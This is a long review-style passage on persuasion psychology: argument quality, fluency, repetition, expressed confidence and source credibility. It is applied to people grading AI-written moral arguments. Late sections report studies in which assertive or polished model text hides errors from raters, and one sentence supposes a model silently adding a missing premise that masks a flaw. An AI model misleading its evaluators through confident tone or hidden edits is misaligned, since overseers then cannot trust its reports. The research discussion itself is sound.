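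The 2,365 students in this replication found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the difference was much smaller than in the 1983 study. If ratings follow a bell curve, the 1983 result implies that a student who read the strong arguments would give a higher rating than a student who read the weak ones about 95 times in 100. In the replication, the figure was about 60. This difference was no larger among students who enjoyed thinking, either overall or at any single university. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

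Petty and Cacioppo objected to the replication's methods, which did differ from the original's. To save time, for example, the researchers had measured enjoyment of thinking with six questions, while the first version of the scale had 34. In 2017 Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of these objections by comparing the Many Labs 3 procedure with a revised one, and found the original pattern only with the revised procedure.

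The replicators then repeated this comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*). With the revised procedure, people who enjoyed thinking did respond more to the quality of the arguments, as Petty and Cacioppo had found. But the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and his co-authors had estimated, accounting for only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's responses. The replicators also did not find that the revised procedure worked significantly better than the Many Labs 3 one, though they still recommended it, with large samples, for future studies.

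Failed replications usually still fail when their procedures are improved. *Many Labs 5* tested ten findings whose original authors had expressed concerns about the planned replication procedures. It ran those procedures alongside versions revised after expert review. On the more favourable of two analyses, the revised versions produced correlations only 0.014 larger on average. None of the ten was a test of the elaboration likelihood model, so this gives only a general reason to doubt that procedural flaws explain most of the disagreement.

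Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis is more favourable to the model. It pooled earlier tests of the model's predictions about argument quality, and the results broadly supported them. The pooled average depends on which studies were published, though, and the first published estimates of an effect are often too large. Overall, the evidence suggests that people who think more about a message do respond more to the quality of its arguments, but the effect is smaller than the early experiments implied. The 2016 and 2017 replications tested a personality trait, so they show little about whether having a stake in an issue changes how people read, which was the question in the exam experiment.

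### How drafts became strong or weak

All these studies depend on messages that the researchers classed as strong or weak. Petty and Cacioppo wrote a pool of arguments and had students think about each one and write down what came to mind. They classed an argument as strong if the thoughts were mainly favourable and weak if they were mainly objections. In their 1986 book they made this the definition, so a strong message is one for which people told to think about it generate thoughts that "are predominantly favorable".

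The definition guarantees that strong arguments persuade careful readers better than weak ones, so O'Keefe compared this finding to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. Suppose an experimenter gives "strong" and "weak" messages to people who are thinking hard, and both persuade equally well. The experimenter couldn't count this result against the claim, and would have to conclude that the arguments didn't differ in strength or that the readers weren't thinking hard.

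The exam experiment still tested predictions that could have failed. The pretest established only that thoughtful students liked some arguments better than others. It did not guarantee that this difference would shrink among students who expected to graduate before the exam came in, or that the Carnegie Commission's name would matter more to them. The circularity affects only the claim that careful thought leads people to better arguments, because the researchers had no measure of "better" apart from the reactions of people who had thought carefully.

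One of the strong arguments shows that the pretest did not measure soundness. It describes a five-year study in which average grades at Duke University supposedly rose by 31 per cent after the university introduced a comprehensive exam, compared with 8 per cent at similar universities without one. This is better evidence than a friend with a good job, because it includes a comparison. But Duke might have changed its teaching at the same time, or its lecturers might have started to mark more generously. The argument would also be unsound if the study had never taken place, though students would have found it just as impressive.

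A pretest's result also depends on who takes it. Another of the strong arguments was that graduates would earn higher starting salaries, which students welcome. Employers who pay those salaries might have thought of objections, and the same argument would then have counted as weak. An argument's soundness does not depend on who judges it. Belief bias can make the problem worse for moral arguments. If the pretest group opposes the death penalty, a bad argument against it may come out as strong.

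O'Keefe nevertheless thinks the strong messages were better. Their evidence was more relevant and their sources had less to gain, so he finds it plausible that careful readers were responding to real quality. But he points out that nobody can establish this without a standard of quality independent of readers' reactions.

### Likely consequences and attractive ones

An argument for a policy usually claims that the policy will have a certain effect and that the effect is good. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, called support for the first claim "argument strength" and support for the second "argument valence". They objected that Petty and Cacioppo's messages mixed the two up, since a message can be better in either way. When Areni and Lutz asked people to judge the exam arguments on both, people rated Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments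 as more attractive than the weak ones, but not as more likely to be right about what the exam would do.

*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) reports the same problem in later persuasion research. Some "weak" arguments were about smaller benefits than the strong ones, some were about things that didn't interest the participants, and some were about consequences they would dislike. An argument of the last kind is an objection to the proposal. For example, one of Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments was that the exam would make students more anxious. A student could turn against the exam after hearing this because she didn't want the anxiety, without finding any mistake in the reasoning.

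Researchers in Nijmegen tried to separate the two qualities. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, examined 18 of the exam arguments with a checklist of critical questions. For an argument from cause and effect, for example, they asked whether anything else could explain the result. About 25 per cent of the answers for the weak arguments were negative, compared with 3 per cent for the strong ones. The weak arguments did worse on both likelihood and attractiveness. So O'Keefe was right that the strong arguments were better by an independent standard, and the people in Areni and Lutz's experiment had apparently missed the difference in likelihood.

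The Nijmegen researchers then wrote two versions of their own arguments in favor of an oral final exam. Both listed higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries as benefits, but one contained three weaknesses.

| Promised benefit | Better version | Weakened version |
|---|---|---|
| Higher grades | Grades rose by 34 per cent after the exam came in | The same, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials |
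| Better teaching | The Ministry of Education vouched for the improvement | A lecturer vouched for it |
| Higher salaries | Examples from two universities | One example, from a hotel and catering school |

Sixty students each read one of the two versions. Half of them believed that their own university would introduce the exam the following year, and half that another university might do so in about ten years. The versions had almost the same effect on their attitudes, even among those who expected to take the exam. The students also wrote down their thoughts, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned any of the weaknesses. That number is low partly because half the students had read the better version, which had no planted weaknesses. Still, almost nobody pointed out that the tutorials were an obvious alternative explanation for the higher grades.

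With only 30 readers for each version, the experiment would have missed a moderate difference in attitudes about half the time. But Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, found much the same in a further experiment that varied likelihood, attractiveness and readers' involvement separately. Readers responded to how attractive the consequences were, but not to how well the text showed that they would happen. This was true whether or not readers had a stake in the matter, which the elaboration likelihood model does not predict.

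A reader can think hard about an argument and still judge it mainly by whether she likes what it promises. Reading a moral argument for banning live animal exports, she will readily notice that less animal suffering would be good, but she may not ask whether a ban would reduce suffering or only move it to countries with worse slaughterhouses.

These experiments may underestimate what evaluators can do, because nobody told the students to look for mistakes. The Missouri students thought their job was to rate a radio recording, and the Nijmegen students only had to list their thoughts for three minutes. When Petty and colleagues asked about argument quality, the students rated the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones 4.5. But the arguments also differed in how attractive their promises were, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the students noticed any flaws.

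## Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Readers who aren't checking an argument for mistakes still notice how easy it is to read. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency. Wänke and Hansen (2015) describe experiments in which people liked things more, and were more inclined to think statements true, when the material was easy to take in. The evidence for these effects is strong for repeated statements, weaker for clear type and rhyme, and thin for whole arguments.

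### How ease becomes a judgement

In a review, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) distinguish ease of seeing from ease of understanding. Sharp contrast between the type and the page helps a reader make out the words, while common words or familiar ideas help her grasp the meaning.

Suppose a reader who has never heard of Osorno sees the sentence "Osorno is in Chile" in dark, sharp type. She notices that the sentence is easy to read, but not that the type makes it so. She takes the ease as a reaction to the claim itself, and guesses that the claim is true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people make this mistake because they are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them.

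Her guess follows a rule that often works, because true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones in everyday life. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, say that people learn this connection from experience. A coherent argument is also easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease can be a fair reason to think better of an argument. The rule fails when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth.

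If people learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite. Christian Unkelbach tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007). He trained participants on statements where the easily read ones tended to be false, and afterwards they rated easy statements as less true than hard ones. In a further experiment, colour contrast made statements easy to read during training, and participants then applied the lesson to statements that were easy because they had seen them before. So people seem to apply what they learn about one source of ease to another, and what they infer from ease depends on whether easy statements have tended to be true in their experience.

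### Repeated statements

In the usual experiment, people read a list of trivia that few of them could check, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Later they rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements. They rate the old ones higher, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled the early studies and estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.39 or 0.50 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The small studies reported suspiciously large effects, probably because researchers had published fewer of the small studies that found no effect. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues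 estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would then get a higher rating than a new one about 60 times in 100.

The average conceals a lot of variation, and part of it depends on what people did or learned when they first saw the statements.

| What people did or learned at the first reading | Average effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
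|---|---|
| Just read or listened | 0.47 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting a statement was | 0.42 |
| Judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 |
| Received a sign that a particular statement was false | −0.18 |

These averages come from different sets of studies, which also differed in other ways, but judging each statement still helped after Ye and colleagues accounted for those differences. A general warning that some of the statements might be false did not reliably help. An evaluator who asks whether each premise is true as she reads it may therefore be better protected than one who has only heard that arguments can mislead. The protection seems to wear off after about two days.

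The more often people see a statement, the more they believe it, though with diminishing returns. When Hassan and Barber showed people trivia up to 27 times, the second encounter raised truth ratings the most. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, a preregistered study by Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), 567 participants gave repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap was smaller a month later, but still there.

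Unlike trivia, moral claims can't be checked by looking up the answer. For statements that nobody can verify, such as opinions and meaningless sentences, Ye and colleagues estimated a repetition effect of 0.31, similar to the effect for facts, but from only 12 results. The repeated wording does not have to be identical. An essay against zoos might call the animals "prisoners", then "inmates", then "creatures serving a life sentence". The reader meets the same contestable claim three times and may find it obvious by the third. The experiments used lists of separate statements, so we can only guess whether repetition within an essay has the same force.

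Ease of reading may also be only part of the explanation. A rival account, the referential theory, holds that a statement seems true when the ideas in it are well connected in the reader's memory, and that repetition strengthens those connections. Colour helps distinguish the two explanations, because printing a sentence in dark blue makes it easier to read without teaching the reader new connections.

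### Clear type and rhyme

The best-known test using colour is *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999). In it, 229 students read 32 statements on a white screen, each saying that a city was in a particular country. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others were in fainter green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones at chance level. But the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect of repetition.

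Even that estimate may be too high. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied the colour contrast of statements in two online studies. They also tested whether ease matters mainly when it is unexpected, by switching suddenly from faint statements to clear ones. People read the high-contrast statements faster, but neither the contrast nor the switch changed their judgements of truth. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought. Either the ease of seeing words has very little effect on judgements of truth, or repetition does more than make reading easier.

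Rhyme has a larger effect, although it is less clear that ease causes it. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings and replaced one of the rhyming words in each with a synonym, so that "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each read ten original sayings and twenty altered ones. On a nine-point scale, they rated the rhyming sayings 6.38 for accuracy as descriptions of human behaviour, and the two altered versions 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 said they did not think rhyming sayings were more accurate.

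The students found the versions equally easy to understand, which doesn't fit the fluency explanation well. But all the ratings were around 7 out of 9, so the scale may have been too coarse to detect a small difference. *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), a second study by the same researchers, found that rhyme's advantage shrank when people were told to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. This suggests that people can partly discount the effect if they are aware of it.

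Later researchers measured ease of reading directly. Blohm, Dera and Willems, in *Rhyme as reason*, tracked the eye movements of 54 people reading Dutch couplets. Readers found the rhyming versions more meaningful but generally did not read them more easily. Where rhyme did change the time they spent on the rhyming words, that change explained about 11 per cent of the variation in rhyme's effect on meaningfulness. University of Waterloo researchers studied phrases that reverse their own words, like "all for one and one for all". They reported on PsyPost, a psychology news site, that 186 students judged these phrases more accurate than paraphrases, and that faster responses explained part of the difference. Ease seems to be one cause of the effect, and the pleasure of a well-made phrase may be another.

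A rhyme can also distract from a missing step in an argument. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial, his lawyer Johnnie Cochran told the jury that if the gloves didn't fit, they must acquit. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh point out that the jury had to consider all the evidence, not just the gloves. Few jurors would have accepted the same demand if Cochran had said, "If the gloves are too small, you must ignore everything else."

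### Explanations that only sound informative

An explanation can also seem good because it contains impressive but irrelevant material. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and her co-authors gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. Half the explanations also included irrelevant information about the brain. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A bad explanation was, in effect, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The version with neuroscience attributed the same mistakes to circuits in the frontal lobe.

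In one study, 81 participants without training in neuroscience and 22 students taking a course on it found bad explanations much more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments, Bennett and McLaughlin found a small but reliable effect overall. It was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it than when they rated how convincing it was.

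Ease of reading can't easily explain why people prefer explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, since a clause about frontal circuitry makes a sentence longer and harder. The extra material more likely makes readers feel they have understood something, and they credit the explanation for that feeling. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found the same preference in other sciences. People liked explanations that referred to a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation from biology, even when the reference was irrelevant. Moral arguments can seem stronger for the same reason. For example, "Cheating is wrong because it activates brain regions involved in disgust" mentions the brain but doesn't explain why disgust should settle whether cheating is wrong.

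Some sentences seem deep without having a clear meaning. Gordon Pennycook and his co-authors (2015) used websites that string fashionable spiritual words into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". On average, students rated the profundity of these sentences at about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and some students were consistently more receptive than others. The sentences are easy to read because they are short and grammatical, but their vagueness probably matters too, since a reader who can't find a meaning may assume there is one.

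### Does hard-to-read type make people think?

If ease makes readers less careful, a typeface that is hard to read might make them more careful. Adam Alter and his co-authors reported this effect in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the puzzles in clear type, 90 per cent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in small, faint type.

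The result did not replicate. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and their co-authors pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, about 7,000 participants in all. Hard-to-read type made people slightly slower and no more accurate. They also found no benefit when they looked separately at more and less able people, at tests on paper and on screen, and at different settings.

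Those puzzles test arithmetic. The most informative experiment on arguments is the one by Trippas and colleagues on syllogisms. Its clear-type group had a sensitivity of 0.92, while another 38 students, who read the same kinds of syllogism in a light grey, italic script typeface, had a sensitivity of only 0.51. With a neutral criterion, the first group would accept 32 per cent of invalid arguments and the second 40 per cent. The difference in sensitivity was larger among students with higher scores on a reasoning test (1.35 against 0.81) than among those with lower scores (0.60 against 0.21). The hard typeface also did not reduce the influence of belief on the criterion. With 76 students the evidence for a loss is only moderate, and an earlier study by Valerie Thompson and others found no effect in either direction, so neither result suggests that difficult type helps.

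The same experiment gives a small reason to doubt that easy-to-read type makes arguments look better. Students who read clear type were no readier to say "valid" than the other group. Their criterion, averaged over believable and unbelievable conclusions, was −0.22, compared with −0.27 for the other group. However, each student saw only one typeface and had nothing to compare it with.

Trippas and colleagues suggest that deciphering hard-to-read text uses up mental effort that students need for reasoning. An evaluator who wants to slow down should therefore work through the argument, for example by judging each premise, rather than use a hard-to-read typeface.

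### Polished AI prose and clear arguments

Language models write grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject. In people's writing, a muddled paragraph is some evidence of muddled thought, because the same person produced both under the same limits of time and skill. The connection is probably weaker for a language model, which can write just as smoothly when the argument is missing a step. Unkelbach's experiments suggest that evaluators could learn to stop treating polished prose as a sign of sound reasoning if they regularly found out which polished arguments were flawed, but on moral questions they seldom find out.

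There is little direct evidence on whether readers treat ease of reading as a sign of truth in AI text. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had GPT-4 write answers with particular defects and asked people and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models to copy ChatGPT's style. Crowd workers rated the results about as highly as ChatGPT's own answers, although most of the gap in factual accuracy remained. Both studies used models from 2023 and mostly non-moral questions, and neither varied ease of reading while keeping the reasoning the same. Debates in which judges ranked a fluent AI system first also don't separate the effect of fluency from the effect of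 reasoning.

If ease of reading made an argument seem 0.37 standard deviations stronger, as repetition does for single statements, the effect would matter most when an evaluator compares two arguments. If only the flawed one is easy to read, an evaluator with a d′ of 1 would pick the good one about 67 times in 100 instead of 76. If she judges arguments one at a time and all of them are easy to read, her d′ would still be 1, but she would accept 81 per cent of the good ones instead of 69, and 45 per cent of the flawed ones instead of 31.

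Clarity is more useful when it helps readers see what each premise claims and how the conclusion is supposed to follow, because they can then check the argument. An argument can be pleasant to read without being clear in this way.

- The state must protect people's freedom. Someone who can't afford a dentist isn't free to have her teeth treated. So the state must pay for her dentist.
- The state must stop people from interfering with each other's choices. Someone who can't afford a dentist lacks the money for treatment, though nobody is interfering with her. So the state must pay for her dentist.

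The first argument uses "free" in two senses, and the second replaces the word with what it means each time, which makes the gap obvious. Someone who favours free dental care can admit the gap and argue instead that the state should also give people the means to choose. Rewriting arguments this way makes flawed ones look worse and leaves good ones intact, so it should raise d′. If it raised the evaluator's d′ from 1 to 1.5 and her criterion stayed neutral, she would accept 77 per cent of good arguments and 23 per cent of flawed ones.

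An evaluator could ask a language model to rewrite an argument this way before she grades it. She would have to compare the rewrite with the original, because the model might add a missing premise without mentioning it, which would hide the flaw she was supposed to find.

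## Expressed confidence as a sign of accuracy

Readers also respond to how sure a writer sounds. Neither "Opt-out organ donation saves lives" nor "I think opt-out organ donation saves lives" gives any evidence, but many readers will assume that the first writer knows more. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It is a sensible rule if writers are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. A calibrated forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days will see rain on about 70 of them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, cite evidence that confidence and accuracy often go together, but that the link can be weak or sometimes absent.

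### What calibrated confidence is worth

In an invented example, Anna and Ben answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and get the same 70 right. Anna says she is certain about 50 of her answers, and 45 of those are right. She says she is guessing on the other 50, and 25 of those are right. Ben says he is certain about all 100.

Carla has to answer all 100 questions with help from one of them. On her own she would be right 60 per cent of the time, whatever the question. If Anna advises her, she can follow Anna's certain answers and use her own judgment on the rest, which gives her 45 + 30 = 75 right answers. If Ben advises her, she can't tell his guesses from his knowledge, so she does best to follow him every time and get 70. Anna is the more useful adviser, though the two are equally accurate. But if Carla chooses the more confident adviser, she will choose Ben, and if she thinks his certain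 answers are as reliable as Anna's, she will expect 90 of them to be right.

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in two of the experiments, an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was.

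Sah and colleagues point out another possible reason for the preference. The two advisers always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and they were right about 18 of 24 stocks. They differed only in that the overconfident adviser's stated probability was 15 percentage points higher, 80 per cent where the other said 65. Each time they were right, his forecast was closer to what happened. A student who compared them stock by stock could have concluded that he was more accurate, without being impressed by confidence itself.

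### When errors come to light, and when they don't

People trust an overconfident speaker less once they discover her mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge the testimony of witnesses. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a version with two witnesses to a car accident. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the less confident one more credible. In a later article, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explained that people assume a speaker's confidence is justified until they get evidence about how well it matches her accuracy.

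To test this, Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Accurate estimates gave them a chance to win a prize. After each estimate, participants saw advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could revise their answer. Some advisers expressed 95 per cent confidence on average, and others 30 per cent. For the first five photographs, some advisers were always right and others were always wrong by at least 20 pounds, and participants learned the true weight each time.

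Confidence raised participants' average credibility rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 out of 5, and lowered their rating of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23. It made no significant difference to how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice.

In a second experiment with 377 people, some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could pay one lottery ticket to find out. A photograph could earn them at most two tickets. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely).

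| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. Without feedback, participants followed wrong advice as closely as right advice. They also followed confident advisers more closely than their credibility ratings would suggest. Participants gave a confident, accurate adviser a credibility rating of 4.41 when they could see that he was right and 3.54 when they could not, but they moved their estimates about as far in both cases (0.84 and 0.89). So people may say they are reserving judgement about a confident source and still follow its advice.

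An adviser's confidence also made people less likely to check. Among those who could buy feedback, 53 per cent of people with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35 per cent of people with a confident one. An evaluator who reacts the same way will look up fewer of the claims, including false ones, in an argument that sounds certain.

Contested moral claims are most like the condition without feedback. Nobody announces the correct answer to whether eating meat is wrong, so a writer who has been sure about it for years is never shown to be mistaken. Sah and colleagues make the same point about matters of opinion. A moral writer can still make factual mistakes, and the car accident experiment suggests that these would damage a confident writer's credibility more than a less confident writer's, even when the mistakes have little to do with the main claim.

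Speakers also have reasons to hide their doubts. In a working paper, Backus and Little (2018) argue that admitting uncertainty hurts an expert's reputation because incompetent experts are more likely to lack the answer. In their model, checking whether experts turn out to be right is never enough to make them admit ignorance. They can answer honestly only when the model accounts for the problem's difficulty. Moral philosophers are in a similar position, since a reader who thinks a moral question is easy will mistake careful doubt for ignorance.

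Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

### When good arguments beat confident people

The participants who guessed weights had only a number and a confidence level to go by, but readers of an argument can also examine its reasons. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether those reasons can outweigh confidence.

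In one of their puzzles, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her.

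In an online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle and then read another participant's argument for the right one, printed without any sign of confidence. After reading it, 65 of them (39 per cent) changed their answer. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle changed their answer after reading an argument for the wrong one. The people who had been surest of the wrong answer were no less likely to change it than the others.

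A control experiment shows that readers were following the logic. The researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which made "cannot be determined" the correct answer, and showed people the same arguments as before. Only 1 of the 26 who had answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. If the original argument's wording or tone had persuaded people, more of them should have switched here too.

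Trouche and colleagues then had students discuss the original puzzle in groups of three to five. In 11 groups at least one member had already solved it, and all 11 adopted the right answer, although in four the most confident member had been wrong. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, reports a related experiment with large groups. A correct but surprising answer spread when people could discuss it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

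Arguing did not always lead a group to the right answer. In one of the problems that Trouche and colleagues gave to 10-year-olds, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10. When a child had the right answer but was not the most confident in the group, the group got this problem right in only 4 of 7 cases, compared with 11 of 12 for two other problems. The researchers suggest that some children could do the sum but could not explain why €10 was wrong.

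Confidence also mattered more in some earlier studies. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted her answer. When she was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted it anyway. Another study found that people who were the only ones with the right answer often kept quiet if they were unsure of it, so their arguments had no chance to persuade anyone.

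Good arguments most reliably outweigh a speaker's confidence when listeners know enough to recognise a correct solution. Trouche and colleagues note that when experts had long disputed the answer to a problem, arguments for the accepted answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. Moral questions are usually of this kind. But an invalid step in a moral argument can be as easy to demonstrate as the answer to the marriage puzzle, so a hesitant evaluator who spots one has a good chance of persuading a confident colleague.

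### Assertive and hedged AI text

Evaluators who grade AI text often work alone, with no colleague to point out what they have missed. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how the tone of the text affects them. The researchers gave five language models from 2023 (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B, two of Cohere's Command models and Llama 2 13B) hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously when summarising news, describing products and explaining how to do things. One group of crowd workers marked errors, another rated quality and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

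Crowd workers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' count is not neutral, since they knew what they were testing, but the crowd workers erred in the direction that the confidence heuristic predicts.

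Assertiveness and rated quality were strongly correlated (0.68). This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. But if a confident tone does raise ratings, companies that train models on people's ratings will teach them to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data. At any given level of rated quality, it sounded more assertive than the other models, though the models differed in other ways too.

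Hedged wording could help evaluators if it reflected the model's own uncertainty. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, which users normally don't see. In the experiments, 301 people read exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

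People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The answers were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Someone who knows how the models do on easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy, so the overestimate may be smaller in everyday use.

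In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's measured confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

The improvement depends on how well expressed confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and an evaluator knows nothing about the subject. If every answer sounds certain, or every answer sounds doubtful, she can't use the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones, and her d′ is 0. Now suppose 50 answers sound certain, of which 45 are right, and 50 sound doubtful, of which 15 are right. If she accepts only the certain ones, she accepts 75 per cent of the right answers and 12.5 per cent of the wrong ones,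 for a d′ of about 1.8. Telling a model to sound less certain about everything would make her criterion stricter without raising her d′.

Neither study used moral arguments, and the models in both are now old. Newer models make different mistakes and may hedge more or less often, but there is less reason to think that readers now respond differently to a confident tone.

### Certainty about facts, moral premises and inferences

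A moral argument can present several claims as certain, as in this invented example: "Opt-out donation certainly increases the number of transplants. Obviously, the state may take organs from anyone who died without objecting. Clearly, then, every country should adopt an opt-out system."

The word "certainly" applies to a factual claim, which an evaluator can check against transplant figures from countries that changed their rules. Checking takes time, so she is in a similar position to the participants who had to pay for feedback, and the confident wording may discourage her from checking.

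"Obviously" describes a moral premise here. Careful people have no agreed way to settle such premises, so nobody can measure how well calibrated a writer is about them. But "obviously" also suggests that few informed people would disagree, which an evaluator can check. Many people think the state needs a person's explicit consent, so the word is misleading even if the premise is right.

"Clearly, then" expresses confidence in the inference, which is invalid. The premises establish at most that countries may adopt the system and that it has a benefit, but the conclusion is that they should adopt it. The same flaw is easier to see in this argument: "Waking children at five gives them more time to study. Parents may wake their children at five. So all parents should." Confident wording is easiest to rebut in a case like this, because an evaluator needs no outside information to show that the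 inference fails.

Hedges can also mislead, because a reader may take them as a sign of care even when the conclusion is overconfident. If a writer is 80 per cent sure of each of two premises, a valid argument from them guarantees only 60 per cent confidence in the conclusion. An AI argument with "probably" in front of both premises and "we must" in the conclusion is therefore overconfident unless it includes other support for the conclusion.

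An evaluator can delete words like "certainly" and "obviously" before she grades an argument. She loses information only if the model is right more often when it uses such words. Researchers can test this for factual claims but not for moral premises, which have no agreed answers to check against.

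## Who is thought to be speaking

Readers also respond to who they think wrote an argument, and sometimes they should. If a transplant surgeon signs an argument for opt-out organ donation, her name is a reason to believe its claims about transplant numbers, but not a reason to think its conclusion follows from them.

### When the source is a reason to believe

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, worked out how much a source should count. They extended Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian treatment of fallacies to cover the person who reports the evidence. The chance of hearing a report if the claim is true depends on how reliable that person is:

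P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula for a false claim is the same, with "false" in place of "true".

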